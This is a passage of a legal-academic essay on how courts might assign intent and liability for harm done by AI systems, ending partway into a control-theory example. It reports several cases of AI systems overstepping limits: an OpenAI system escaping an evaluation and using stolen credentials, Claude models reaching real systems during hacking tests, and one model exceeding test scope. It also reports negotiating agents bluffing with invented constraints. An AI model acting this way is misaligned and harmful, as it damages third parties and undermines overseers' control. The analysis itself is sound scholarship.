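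A copyright claimant does not need to prove intent to show infringement, but wilful infringement can raise the damages to $150,000 per work. AI companies that train models on other people's works often rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts normally assess it by comparing one new work with one original, which makes little sense for a model that can produce endless new works. Ayres and Balkin would make the defence depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce copying. These might include filters on prompts, filters that block output matching large chunks of the training data, and a procedure for removing works when their owners ask. A company that had done enough would keep the defence even if some copies slipped through, so a novelist whose chapter was copied would lose her case.

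*Walters v. OpenAI* tested part of this approach. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings he had seen and how soon he found the error. It also found no evidence of negligence, because Walters had not identified any precaution that a careful developer would have taken but OpenAI did not. Walters argued that releasing a system that makes up statements about people was itself careless, but the court thought that accepting this argument would amount to imposing strict liability. The court also treated Walters as a public figure and found no evidence that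 OpenAI had acted with actual malice.

The court could decide whether OpenAI had been careful without knowing why ChatGPT produced that sentence, which supports Ayres and Balkin. But it kept the actual malice test and applied it to OpenAI, whereas they would have held the company to a standard of reasonable care. It also gave the warnings more weight than Ayres and Balkin would. The claim would probably have failed under their standard too, since Walters did not prove negligence either.

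### Intent at every stage

Hilbert, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. His account starts from the fact that somebody has to choose a goal before training can begin, even with methods that engineers call "unsupervised". For instance, a language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text, a task people chose because it makes a model learn language. Hilbert reserves "intention" for the human act of choosing a goal and endorsing it, so by his definition a component can have goals but no intentions.

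He divides the life of a system into five layers and finds deliberate human choices in each. The right-hand column applies them to the wheat case.

| Layer | Who makes the choices | In the wheat case |
|---|---|---|
| **0. Objective** | Investors and the developer | The developer trains the component to maximise average profit and sets no penalty for cancelled orders. |
| **1. Training and alignment** | The developer | The developer selects five years of order records and builds a simulated market from them. |
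| **2. Deployment** | The company that offers or runs the system | The firm connects the component to a live exchange and lets it trade without approval. |
| **3. Use** | The person who gives instructions | A trader tells the component which contracts to trade and how much money it may risk. |
| **4. Continuing care** | Users and operators | Managers read the daily reports, or fail to, and can switch the component off. |

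These choices rarely fix the exact output, and Hilbert uses dice to show how this affects responsibility. The maker of a one-sided die knows what every roll will show and so intends that result, whereas the maker of a fair six-sided die intends only the odds. If a roll of the fair die does harm, its maker may still have been reckless or negligent, depending on how foreseeable the harm was. Suppose harm follows only when the same number comes up five times in a row. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01 percent, which is about right for one chosen number, but the chance for any number is (1/6)⁴, or about 0.08 percent. A clear warning might then shift responsibility to a user who kept rolling. Hilbert describes a large language model as a die with astronomically many sides. Its developer chooses the process that sets the odds, but not what the model tells a particular user.

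The dice analogy is a good answer to a developer who says that nobody told the component to place fake orders. But the maker of a fair die can calculate its odds, while a developer mostly learns a model's odds by testing it, and the rarest outputs may never appear in a test.

Hilbert would have courts determine liability by settling three questions for each of these layers. The first is attribution, or whether the conduct belongs to the party at that layer and under what description it was intentional. The wheat developer, for example, intended to maximise profit but may not have intended to deceive other traders. The second is causation, or whether choices at that layer caused the harm and whether the harm was foreseeable. If the behaviour emerged from training without anyone asking for it, the court would consider whether harm of that kind was a typical danger of running such a system,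 and whether a safer design was reasonably available. The third is apportionment, or how to divide the loss given the first two answers. A court that held the firm 70 percent responsible and the developer 30 percent would order them to pay the cooperative $1.4 million and $600,000 respectively. If it could not separate their contributions, it could let the cooperative collect the full $2 million from either.

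Hilbert gives no rule for turning degrees of intent into percentages, and he admits the shares are hard to prove when several companies build one system. He also overstates how far courts have gone. He presents four American cases as converging on his conclusion, but in three of them (*Anderson v. TikTok*, *Mobley v. Workday* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*) the judges had decided only that claims could go ahead.

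### Taking design decisions apart

Both versions assume that a court can judge design choices in technology it does not fully understand. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, argue that courts already do this when a claim is openly about design. In *Rider v. Township of Freehold*, a New Jersey case, a driver died after his BMW hit a utility pole, which entered the passenger compartment. Experts for his side criticised a gap between the front and rear subframes and a thin sheet-metal floor, and described designs that would have kept more of the pole out. The jury awarded just under $7 million. The judges relied on experts, as they would have to with software.

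Design decisions in software are easier to overlook, partly because engineers hide them on purpose. Programmers build large systems out of parts that they describe only by their inputs, their outputs and the relationship between them, a practice called abstraction. It spares users from having to know what happens inside a part, but it also suggests who should deal with which problem. Selbst and colleagues imagine a learned component that checks images for tumours. The developer trained it on evenly lit images. A doctor gives it one taken with a bright light in the room, and it misses a cancer. The lighting would look like the doctor's responsibility if the developer had specified evenly lit images, but like the developer's if the specification had said only "images". A court can decide for itself who should have dealt with the lighting, without examining the component's weights.

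A court can examine the choice of what to predict in the same way. Some American judges use statistical tools to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date. The relevant question for bail is whether the defendant will deliberately stay away, but a designer may train the tool on every missed appearance, including those that a text-message reminder would have prevented. A lawyer could discover this from the tool's documentation and argue that its scores measure the wrong thing. Similarly, an employer accused of discrimination may say that it bought its hiring tool off the shelf and could only accept or reject it as it was. Selbst and colleagues want courts to ask whether the tool could have been different before accepting that answer, though they allow that the employer might be blameless.

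This makes even a strong black box much less of an obstacle to proving carelessness, but it helps less with proving causation. An engineer can explain how a connected frame resists impact with a pole. An expert who says that a penalty for cancelled orders would have saved the cooperative may have to train a second component with that penalty to test the claim.

### Intending a result or only risking it

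Much of Hilbert's language suggests that people who choose an objective intend whatever the system does to achieve it. He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to a chosen end. A burglar who breaks a window, for example, cannot say that he intended only to be indoors. But the burglar chose to break the window, whereas the wheat developer chose only the goal of profit, and training produced the fake orders. Unless the developer knew about these orders, they were not the developer's chosen means. Similarly, a parcel company that tells its drivers to hurry has not chosen speeding as its means, though it has taken a risk, perhaps an unreasonable one.

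One of Hilbert's examples supports this reading. In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and used stolen credentials to enter the computers of another company, Hugging Face, in an attempt to raise its score. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the system could do. Hilbert says that whoever sets a goal is more responsible when the system pursues it in unexpected ways. That may well be true, but he gives no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the system to attack Hugging Face. Setting a goal that rewards any route to success while switching off safeguards is evidence of recklessness or negligence.

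Hilbert also insists that the chain of human intention never breaks, at least with present systems. Even if one model trains another, somebody put the first model in charge. This is true but proves little, because a hammer used as a weapon also traces back to human choices. A court can use the chain to identify people to investigate, but liability then depends mostly on foreseeability and reasonable care, so in practice Hilbert's position is close to that of Ayres and Balkin.

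A company's awareness of a risk can come closer to knowledge that harm will occur when its product has very many users. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which Hilbert calculates is 630,000 people out of 900 million weekly users. The figure does not show that ChatGPT made them ill, but a company with that many users might be practically certain that its product will hurt someone, without knowing whom. American tort law tends not to treat this as intent. Under the substantial certainty rule, a person who knows that harm is practically certain to follow counts as intending it, but the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* would limit the rule to harm to a particular victim or to someone in a small group in one area. Without that limit, every carmaker would be treated as intending the road deaths it can predict.

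A court can also infer intent more easily when the harm is closely related to the system's objective. A company that trains a recommender system, which picks what each user sees next, to maximise the time that teenagers spend watching should expect that some of them will find it hard to stop. *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Californian case about harm to a young user of Instagram and YouTube, depended on choices of this kind. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from many claims over what other people post. The judge held that this protection did not cover design decisions such as beauty filters, features that maximise engagement and failures to verify age. According to Hilbert, the jury awarded compensatory and punitive damages and found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

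California's statute on punitive damages defines malice as either conduct intended to cause injury or despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. The verdict is therefore consistent with the companies knowing of a danger to children and accepting it, which is closer to recklessness than to intending harm. It still counts against Bathaee's prediction that opacity would usually defeat claims about states of mind. Because the claim was about design, the jurors could reach their finding without learning why the software had recommended any particular video. However, the verdict does not bind other courts, and juries in similar cases may disagree.

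### Offences of deliberate wrongdoing

Ayres and Balkin propose that where the law requires proof of purpose for a human wrongdoer, it should require only proof of unreasonable conduct for the people behind a program. That makes sense for compensation, since the cooperative needs its $2 million whether the firm acted deliberately or carelessly. But a court that convicts someone of manipulation also tells the public what kind of wrong that person did, and a firm that skipped a test has not done what Coscia did. Bathaee's sliding scale has the same weakness. Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law among the areas that depend on intent, but they work through only civil claims and do not say whether anyone should go to prison under the lower standard.

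A legislature could avoid this by keeping manipulation as an offence for people who use software to manipulate, and adding a separate, lesser breach for people who fail to take precautions. A bill introduced by Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner in December 2023 went further. It would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind when AI was involved in a securities law violation, and made people liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. The bill, which Ayres and Balkin cite as a parallel to their own scheme, did not pass before that Congress ended.

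The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, keeps the requirement of intent. It prohibits people from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. It also bans systems intended for some other purposes, such as encouraging suicide or crime. Unequal effects alone do not prove an intent to discriminate, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. A company whose résumé tool learned to mark down women, as Amazon's did, would not violate the ban on discrimination unless someone intended that result, even if the company had tested the tool carelessly. Ayres and Balkin warn about this immunity. The company could still face a claim under federal employment law, which does not always require intent.

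### Negligence or strict liability

The view that responsibility lies in human choices leaves open whether a claimant must show that those choices were bad. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence against the many scholars who prefer a stricter rule. It is about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie chatbots and many other products.

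His main objection to strict liability is that it charges a developer for all the harm a model does, although other people receive much of the benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot would earn its developer $3 million, bring patients benefits worth $10 million and cause $5 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Society would gain $8 million overall. Under strict liability the developer would lose $2 million and withdraw the chatbot, whereas under negligence a careful developer would keep it running. More generally, if *b* is the developer's profit, *e* the benefit to everyone else and *h* the harm, strict liability leads the developer to withdraw a worthwhile product whenever *b* < *h* < *b* + *e*.

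Supporters of strict liability reply that governments can subsidise useful products. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a developer with a general subsidy would still have a reason to make its model refuse any question about topics such as safe doses of a medicine. But under his own position, the injured patients in the example bear $5 million of harm so that other people can benefit.

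He also argues that negligence gives developers better incentives than strict liability when the possible damage exceeds everything they own. For example, a developer worth less than a trillion dollars might choose between a release with a 1 percent risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage and a more profitable release with a 1 percent risk of causing five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has reason to choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release gives it some chance of persuading a jury that it was careful and avoiding bankruptcy. The argument works only if juries can tell a careful release from a careless one. If the jury finds that the developer was careful, the victims get no compensation.

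The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that negligence law deals with precautions, so a developer is not liable under it when a model fails in a way nobody could have predicted or prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a cricket ball, in which Lord Reid said nobody should play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had answered a complaint about dangerous behaviour by calling it impossible to predict or prevent. Developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. California has also prohibited defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence in civil cases. But the court in *Walters* refused to treat the release of an error-prone chatbot as negligent in itself, so Ramakrishnan's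 answer may apply better to physical danger than to false statements.

Makers can insure against harm they cannot anticipate, contrary to Bathaee's objection, because an insurer needs only the rate of losses. If 100,000 people use a component and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss in a given year, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, even though nobody can say who will suffer a loss. If the losses are independent, the total will usually fall between 80 and 120. With *n* users and a small chance *p* of a loss, the typical error is about 1/√(*np*) of the expected total, so it shrinks as the pool grows.

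This calculation requires a known loss rate and independent losses, and learned components can lack both. A new component has no record of claims from which to estimate the rate. If all 100,000 users run the same component, a single faulty update could harm them all at once, so the insurer would face almost no claims in most years and a ruinous number in one. Ramakrishnan adds that people can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways that its risks are hard to insure. Pooling is therefore a good reply to Bathaee for a component with a narrow use and a long record, such as one that reads X-rays in many separate hospitals, but a poor one for a new general-purpose model with millions of users.

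Both liability rules may also discourage developers from looking for danger. A company that tests its model and finds a serious risk has created evidence that it knew about the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks that lawsuits are not enough, and that governments or independent experts should check, before anyone gets hurt, how developers investigate risks.

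Negligence law has another gap that would probably affect the cooperative. American courts generally recognise no duty to avoid causing strangers purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury or damage to property. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a sales program that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. If a human had done it, the customer could sue for deceit, but deceit is an intentional tort and the developer was only negligent. The same problem arises if a shop's automated security system locks in an innocent customer, because false imprisonment usually requires intent too.

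To close the gap, he would have courts recognise a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release systems whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. A developer's liability would still rest on its own carelessness. But to apply the duty to the wheat case, a court would have to decide whether the component's orders would have been manipulation if a human had placed them, and that depends on what the orders were for. Ayres and Balkin would say that the component had no purpose. Ramakrishnan disagrees. He thinks a system that pursues ends in the service of its goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. If he is right, a court that sets out to judge only human choices may still have to work out what the component was trying to do.

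## The view that a system's own conduct can count as intentional

To apply Ramakrishnan's duty to the wheat case, a court would have to decide what the fake orders were for. Gervais and Nay think it could do that without deciding whether the component has a mind. In their view, intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility, and a court may treat a system's conduct as intentional when that serves the purpose of a particular rule. The trading firm or the developer would still have to pay. They disagree with Ayres and Balkin, who deny that programs have intentions, and with writers who would make AI systems legal persons.

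### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay start with areas of law where intent already means something other than a person's private thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man said he was joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. American statutes on electronic commerce go further by recognising contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review. The decision to deploy the system supplies the intent. Criminal courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by imputing an employee's state of mind to the company or by combining what several employees knew.

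These examples don't all support the argument equally well. Contract law can ignore private thoughts because it protects people who relied on what they saw, and breaking a contract doesn't lead to prison. Even in contract cases, courts sometimes look for actual knowledge. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal examined the programmer's state of mind. The company cases are a weaker precedent, because when a court imputes knowledge to a bank, somebody at the bank had that knowledge. In the wheat case nobody may have had the relevant purpose, so the court would have to find it in the component's behaviour.

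### Status, attribution and governance

Gervais and Nay separate three questions that people often conflate when arguing about AI. Status concerns whether a system is a legal person with rights. Attribution concerns when the law assigns intent and responsibility for what the system did, and to whom. Governance concerns how society manages the risk, for example through liability rules, regulation and compulsory insurance. If a court held that the component's orders were manipulative and that the firm must answer for them, it would be deciding only attribution, and the component would gain no right to own property or to sue.

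Gervais and Nay argue that treating a system's conduct as intentional does not amount to granting it personhood, because attribution works one legal rule at a time. A court could treat the conduct as intentional in a compensation claim but not in a criminal trial, whereas a legal person acquires a set of rights and duties all at once. Responsibility also ultimately rests with a human or a company. They compare this to the law on dangerous animals, under which keepers must pay for the harm regardless of whether the animal had a guilty mind.

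To decide when attribution is justified, they would have courts consider five factors:

- **Autonomy:** how far the system chose its own means without human control.
- **Persistence:** whether it kept to an objective and adapted when something got in the way.
- **Reliance:** whether its design predictably leads people to trust it or become attached to it.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did.
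- **Context:** whether the setting is dangerous or the users are vulnerable.

The wheat component would score highly on autonomy and opacity, and also on context, because finance is one of their high-risk settings. Its score on persistence would depend on the records. If the exchange had blocked rapid cancellations and the component had then found another way to push the price down, the case for treating its conduct as purposeful would be stronger.

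Only autonomy and persistence look like evidence of what a system was aiming at. Opacity is not evidence of aims, though it may be a good reason to lighten the claimant's burden of proof, and a dangerous setting is a reason to demand more care. Gervais and Nay would accept some of this, because they say the factors justify attributing intent but do not establish it "metaphysically". But a firm accused of manipulation could fairly complain if a court inferred a purpose partly because nobody could explain the component.

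Their main example from recent litigation is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned the death of a fourteen-year-old chatbot user. As they describe it, the judge's decision depended on the chatbot's design and its foreseeable effect on young users, and did not require the chatbot to have intent either.

### Two experiments

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to find out whether current systems behave in ways that courts associate with purpose. In one, they asked an AI agent to build a working web server that checks its users' identities. Across fifty trials, they introduced faults of varying severity in random order, including missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and settings that became corrupted midway. They recorded how many approaches the agent tried, whether it finished, and whether it switched to a different goal.

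The agent did not switch goals in any of the fifty trials, even when it gave up. It almost never repeated a command that had failed. It finished most often when all four kinds of fault were present, apparently because small fixes could not work, so it started again with a new design, sometimes in another programming language. In several trials it gave up after writing complete code that the faults prevented from running. Gervais and Nay compare these trials to an attempted crime, where a person may have the required purpose even though something made success impossible.

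In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in one hundred sessions. The buyer's instructions were to keep costs down, stay flexible and obtain the source code, and the seller's were to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a template contract or a list of tactics. Every session ended in agreement, usually in fewer than half the permitted exchanges, and the agents added terms that were not in their instructions. They also bluffed consistently, inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints.

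Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the settings were controlled, that they tested only some aspects of autonomy, and that the results do not establish consciousness or moral agency. They also report that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. They offer this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also means that an AI system helped to judge whether an AI system had changed its goal. They give no completion rates, so readers cannot tell how much better the agent did under the worst conditions. Zero changes of goal in fifty trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

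The bigger difficulty is that similar behaviour can have different causes. If a burglar finds the door locked and tries the window, a jury can infer that he wanted to get in, because jurors know what usually makes people do that. The same inference can fail for a learned component. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) discusses an agent that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent seemed to be seeking the coin, but when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

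The bluffing agents may likewise have been trying to get a better price, or they may have been reproducing how negotiations usually go in their training data. Gervais and Nay could answer that the difference does not matter legally. This answer works well in a contract dispute, where a bluff misleads the other side whatever produced it, but poorly in a manipulation case, which depends on the purpose of the orders.

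The experiments are more useful as evidence of what people knew. A company that lets an agent negotiate can now expect it to bluff, and will find it harder to claim later that it was unaware of the risk. Gervais and Nay make this point about recklessness, which requires awareness of a risk.

### A test for what a system intends

Computer scientists have tried to define intent precisely enough to check for it. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that effect. Ward and colleagues use nearly the same test, asking whether some other action would have been just as good for the agent if the effect were going to happen anyway.

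Let *a* be the action that the agent took, *a*′ an alternative, and *O* an effect of *a*. Let *U* be the agent's expected utility, a number for how well it expects to do by its own standard. The agent intends *O* if

*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*a*′, with *O* fixed as it would be under *a*).

If an agent acts for several reasons at once, *O* can be a set of effects, but the set must contain nothing unnecessary.

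Suppose the trading firm holds contracts that will gain $300,000 if the price of wheat falls. The component, which maximises profit, can either place the fake orders, which cost $10,000 in fees, or do nothing. The orders mislead other traders, whose reaction lowers the price, and the cooperative loses $2 million. Placing the orders therefore earns the firm $290,000, while doing nothing earns it zero.

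| Effect | Profit from placing the orders | Profit from doing nothing if the effect happens anyway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price falls | $290,000 | $300,000 | Intended |
| Other traders misjudge the supply | $290,000 | $300,000 | Intended |
| The cooperative loses $2 million | $290,000 | $0 | Side effect |

If the price were going to fall anyway, the component would do better to save the fees, so it intends the fall. It also intends to mislead the other traders, because their mistake is what brings the price down. But suppose that the cooperative were going to lose $2 million in a warehouse fire while the price stayed where it was. The component would still place the orders, so the cooperative's loss is only a side effect. (The price fall and the loss pass the test as a pair, but the price fall passes alone, so the loss is unnecessary.)

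This is close to the distinction the law of manipulation draws, and it requires no view about consciousness. But an expert applying it would have to choose which variables to include, and that choice can change the answer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man and stop. The person who diverts it intends only the hit if the model has separate variables for the hit and the man's death, but intends the death if the model has one variable for both. In the wheat case, the firm's expert could remove the deception from the analysis by drawing a diagram in which orders affect the price directly, with no variable for what other traders believed.

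Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In another of their examples, someone can save two people and ruin his shoes, save one person and keep them clean, or do nothing. He saves one. He intended only to save a life if the comparison is with doing nothing, but he also intended to spare his shoes if it is with saving two people. A court would need rules for making these choices, or each side's expert would pick whatever suited the client.

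The test also requires knowing the component's utility, and the coin game shows that the training objective is only a rough guide to it. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version based on behaviour alone, in which the investigator brings about the effect and checks whether the system then acts differently. When researchers placed a coin directly in front of the game-playing agent, it still went to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not its reason for going there. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course.

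The two versions are equivalent only for a system that adapts optimally to every change, and Ward and colleagues are unsure how closely language models fit that description. In one trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to the subject of the text, or may have made it weigh harmlessness more heavily than helpfulness. Under either explanation, the sentence changed something besides whether the translation would teach the user, which was the only effect being tested.

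### Side effects that a system foresees

The cooperative's lawyers would not be satisfied with calling the harm a "side effect". Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Under their definition he does not intend to destroy the car, but many courts would still hold that he destroyed it knowingly. English lawyers call this oblique intent, and *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), by the computer scientist Hal Ashton, equates it roughly with knowledge in the *Model Penal Code*. In English murder trials, a jury may infer intent from a side effect only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant appreciated that.

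*Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law* (Ashton, 2020) defines direct and oblique intent for software. A system directly intends a result if it chooses an action that can foreseeably cause the result and it aims at that result. Ashton infers the aim from the system's value function, which estimates how well the system can expect to do from each situation it might reach. A system obliquely intends a result if it knows that the result is almost certain to accompany something it directly intends, whether or not it values the result.

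Ashton illustrates this with a delivery drone that crosses a city divided into a three-by-three grid, from the bottom left square to the top right. The central square is a no-fly zone. The drone's only aim is a short flight, so it flies diagonally through the centre, a distance of about 2.8. Its value function rates the central square at −1.4 and the two other squares it could enter first at −2.4, because they are further from the destination. Ashton concludes that the drone directly intended to enter the zone. In another version, the drone plans a route around the zone, with an expected distance of 3.4, but the wind blows it in, so it had no such intent.

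In a third version, the zone is gone, but a new skyscraper stands on the last stretch of the diagonal, and intentionally flying close to it is an offence. The drone's values take no account of the skyscraper. Ashton says the drone obliquely intends to fly close to the building, because it directly intends to fly that stretch and doing so necessarily takes it past the building.

That conclusion assumes that the drone knows about the skyscraper. In the wheat case, a fall in price almost certainly costs money to anyone who has to sell that day, but a component that receives only orders and prices may have no representation of a seller's loss. Ashton points out that many trained systems react to their inputs without a model of the world, so they cannot foresee anything. If a court asked only what the system foresaw, designers could protect themselves by building systems that foresee very little.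 His *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) defines oblique intent without the actor's utility function, which removes one practical obstacle. For systems that foresee nothing, he thinks courts may have to judge intent objectively. This is similar to asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen, which Ayres and Balkin recommend without attributing any intent to the machine.

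### Can a system be reckless?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) used the language of culpability about the company's own models. It concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard in such tests. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which did not include the fourth, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their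 tasks recklessly.

A human tester who believed the assurance about the simulation would not be reckless in the legal sense, but one who saw that the systems were probably real and carried on might be. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two faults in the models, which differ in culpability. A willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task looks like recklessness. Motivated reasoning is closer to negligence, because someone who talks himself into believing that there is no risk is not conscious of one. If he also took care not to check, a court might call him wilfully blind. To decide between recklessness and negligence, a court would need to know what the models had registered about the danger. The models' written reasoning and replays of the tests with changed details provide some evidence of this, but neither is conclusive.

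The models' behaviour can fairly be called "reckless" if that means they carried on despite signs of danger, and the description helps engineers decide what to fix. The description has no legal effect until a court attributes the behaviour to a person or a company. In criminal law, even Gervais and Nay would use the machine's behaviour as evidence of what the people who deployed it must have known, rather than transfer a guilty mind to the machine.

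The evidence of recklessness is mixed here. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, so it knew about them when it ran the tests without safeguards. But Anthropic says the connection to the internet was a mistake. Someone at Anthropic or at the outside company that built the tests was reckless only if they were aware of a substantial risk that the models could reach real systems. If nobody was aware of that risk but a careful company would have checked, the fault was negligence, and Anthropic admits a failure of operational security. Anthropic is also assessing its own conduct, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, with access to staff and transcripts.

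A separate incident bears more directly on human recklessness. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a test in nine of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as it normally did at the time, so its staff knew that the model could reach outside systems. A court would ask whether they also appreciated the risk that it would misuse the connection.

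Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a measure of blame that would apply to people in this position without any finding of intent. It starts with δ, the amount by which an action raised the probability of the harm compared with an alternative, and reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost more:

blame = δ × (*N* − *c*) / *N*,

where *c* is the extra cost of the alternative and *N* determines how far cost counts as an excuse. Suppose that an unchecked test has a 6 percent chance of causing an intrusion and a checked one has a 1 percent chance. Then δ is 0.05, and if *c* is a fifth of *N*, the blame is 0.04. The probabilities need not be the ones the defendant believed. For a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use those that the doctor should have had after reading them. This is the objective standard in numerical form.

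### Who answers for the machine's intent

Gervais and Nay think that if the law treats a system's behaviour as legally meaningless, everyone involved can blame the system's autonomy. In their view, treating the behaviour as intentional and attributing it to the company removes that excuse. They therefore disagree with the concern that attributing intent to a machine might help people avoid responsibility, for example by letting a company say that its software formed the intention and its staff did not.

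Their answer works well where one party is already responsible for another's conduct, as an employer is for an employee's. It works less well for causation, because a third party's deliberate act often counts as an intervening cause. If a court called the component's conduct intentional, the wheat developer could argue that the component's own choice had broken the link between the bad training data and the cooperative's loss. Gervais and Nay observe that courts are less inclined to treat AI as an intervening cause because they see it as an instrument of the party that uses it. That view becomes harder to maintain the more a court describes a system as having purposes of its own.

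Punishment is a harder problem. A court can fine a company and send its managers to prison, but the component has no money, and no one has shown that punishment would mean anything to it. The developer could delete or retrain it, which might prevent further harm but would not punish anyone. Gervais and Nay accept that such a system cannot be deterred or shamed, and that its developer or deployer would pay any fine. They would keep criminal law for people who knowingly create unjustifiable risks, and suggest new endangerment offences that apply even if no harm follows.

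A legal duty can be useful even if nobody can punish the one who owes it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would impose legal duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as people's, and require developers to design agents that obey them. They have in mind agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users but indifferent to the law. Lawsuits are a weak protection against such agents in government, because officials and the state often have immunity. An official who orders an unlawful search of someone's e-mails may never be held liable, but a law-following agent would refuse to carry out the search.

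Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that AI systems can already read and reason about ordinary legal language with some reliability, and that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. They admit that giving duties to software would be a significant change in legal thinking, and compare it to the invention of the corporation as a legal person. Unlike Gervais and Nay, they place the duty on the system itself.

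The wheat component could not obey such a duty by reading the law, because it processes only orders and prices. An agent built on a language model could, but to comply with a ban on manipulation it would have to examine the purpose of its own plan, for example by checking whether it would still place the orders if they misled nobody. Ashton distinguishes the prosecutor's problem of proving a system's intent afterwards from the programmer's problem of ensuring it never intends to break the law. The programmer's task is easier in one respect, because the programmer can run the system as often as necessary before anyone gets hurt. If the agent breaks the law anyway, the cooperative still needs a person or company to sue, and O'Keefe and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to the liability of developers, deployers and users.

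## The engineering view: control the behaviour, whether or not it can be explained

A programmer who must ensure that a system never sets out to break the law faces a version of the old engineering problem of keeping a machine within limits when some of its parts are unreliable or poorly understood. A boiler's safety valve opens at a set pressure, whatever made the pressure rise. On the engineering view, people should treat an opaque learned component much as they treat the boiler, by deciding what it must never do, building the surrounding system to prevent that, and testing the result. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll adds that accountability should rest on records of those decisions and tests rather than on explanations of single outputs.

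Engineers use the word "control" in several senses, though, and a system can be controllable in one sense and uncontrollable in another.

### Steering a system with known equations

Control theory describes a machine by its state, a list of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines what happens next. In the simplest case the state changes according to

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*,

where *x* is the state, *x*′ is its rate of change, and *u* is the input that the operator chooses. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, and *B* describes how the input pushes on it. Under Rudolf Kalman's definition, quoted by Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, a system is controllable if some input can take it from any starting state to any desired state in a finite time.

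If the state consists of *n* numbers, the system is controllable when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*, meaning that *n* of its columns point in independent directions. The input pushes the state directly along the columns of *B*. The system's own dynamics then spread that push along the columns of *AB*, and so on.

Suppose that *A* = diag(1, 2) and *B* = (1, 0). Written out, the equations are

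*x*₁′ = *x*₁ + *u*
*x*₂′ = 2*x*₂.

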